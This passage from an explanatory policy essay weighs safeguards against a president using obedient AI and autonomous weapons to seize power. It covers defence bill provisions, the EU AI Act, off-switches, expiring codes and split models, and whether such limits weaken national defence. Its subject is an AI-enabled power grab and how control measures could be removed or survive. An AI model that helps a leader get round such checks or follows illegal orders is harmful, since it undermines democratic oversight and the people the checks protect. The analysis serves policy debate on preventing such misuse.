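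The draft would do much less to restrain a president. The operators who could stop a weapon would be in his chain of command. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapons would have to follow international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. Its list doesn't mention the Constitution or the limits on using troops at home. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival bills from other Democratic senators. The Pentagon office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

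By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House version with the Senate committee's.

Other federal efforts made less progress. The bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain had passed only the House, in 2024. No federal law required government AI to refuse illegal orders, although O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their own models to avoid illegal acts. The Pentagon's contract policy worked against suppliers' limits on how their AI could be used by requiring them to permit any lawful use.

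The European Union has gone further on policing. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also lets police use live facial recognition in public for only a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims. But the Act exempts military and national security systems, which would matter most in a power grab.

### When the president controls the enforcers

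Most of these safeguards depend on officials who work for the person they are supposed to restrain. A president can ask a friendly legislature to repeal a rule or appoint someone who won't enforce it. With enough obedient AI, he can ignore the rule. Forethought's coup report concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power.

An off-switch or a court order works only if someone notices the danger and acts in time. With an expiring code, a monthly payment or a model split between countries, the president can't keep using the AGI unless someone else agrees. The second kind of safeguard seems to us much more likely to survive a president who already commands the state. It is also the hardest to get a government to accept, because it would interfere with the government's ordinary work every month.

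Weaker safeguards may still be worth having, because removing them takes time and attracts attention. Suppose a president must remove five safeguards, and each time there is a 20% chance that Congress, the courts or his own officers stop him. His chance of removing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The true figure could be higher, since each success may weaken the people who would resist the next. But if he starts while his government still depends on human staff, they get a warning in time to refuse to help him.

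Safeguards could also deter a leader who would seize power only if it looked easy. If they halved both the chance that a president tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds, they would cut the chance of a successful power grab by three-quarters. They would be less likely to deter a president who expected to go to prison after leaving office, because he might try even with poor odds.

All this favours acting early. While politicians don't know which party will hold power when AGI arrives, they have a reason to limit that party's power. Fisher also argues on technical grounds that people need to check the first AGIs while humans still build them, because those systems will then help audit later ones.

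### Would limits weaken a country's defence?

A country that restrains its own AI could lose a war to one that doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues say perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that testing might slow the government's adoption of AI, while foreign rivals might not hesitate. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If falling behind mattered that much, a safeguard that caused a long delay could be more dangerous than the power grab it was meant to prevent.

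How much a safeguard weakens the military depends a great deal on where it applies. Banning autonomous weapons at home or limiting the purchase of Americans' data does little to weaken an army fighting abroad. Amodei supports both measures, but accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies.

Rules that apply in battle have greater drawbacks. A force that needs several approvals may respond too late, and an enemy could steal the codes for an off-switch. An enemy could also exploit machines that follow the laws of war, for example by parking missile launchers beside hospitals. But law-abiding human soldiers face the same tactic, and armies still train them to follow those laws.

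Fisher wants the United States to automate its military and strengthen oversight at the same time. He fears that regulation alone would let China win the race, and that automation alone would give American leaders so much power that the country would never be free again. But fear of a rival speeds up automation much more than oversight. The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but leaves the power to stop the weapons with the military.
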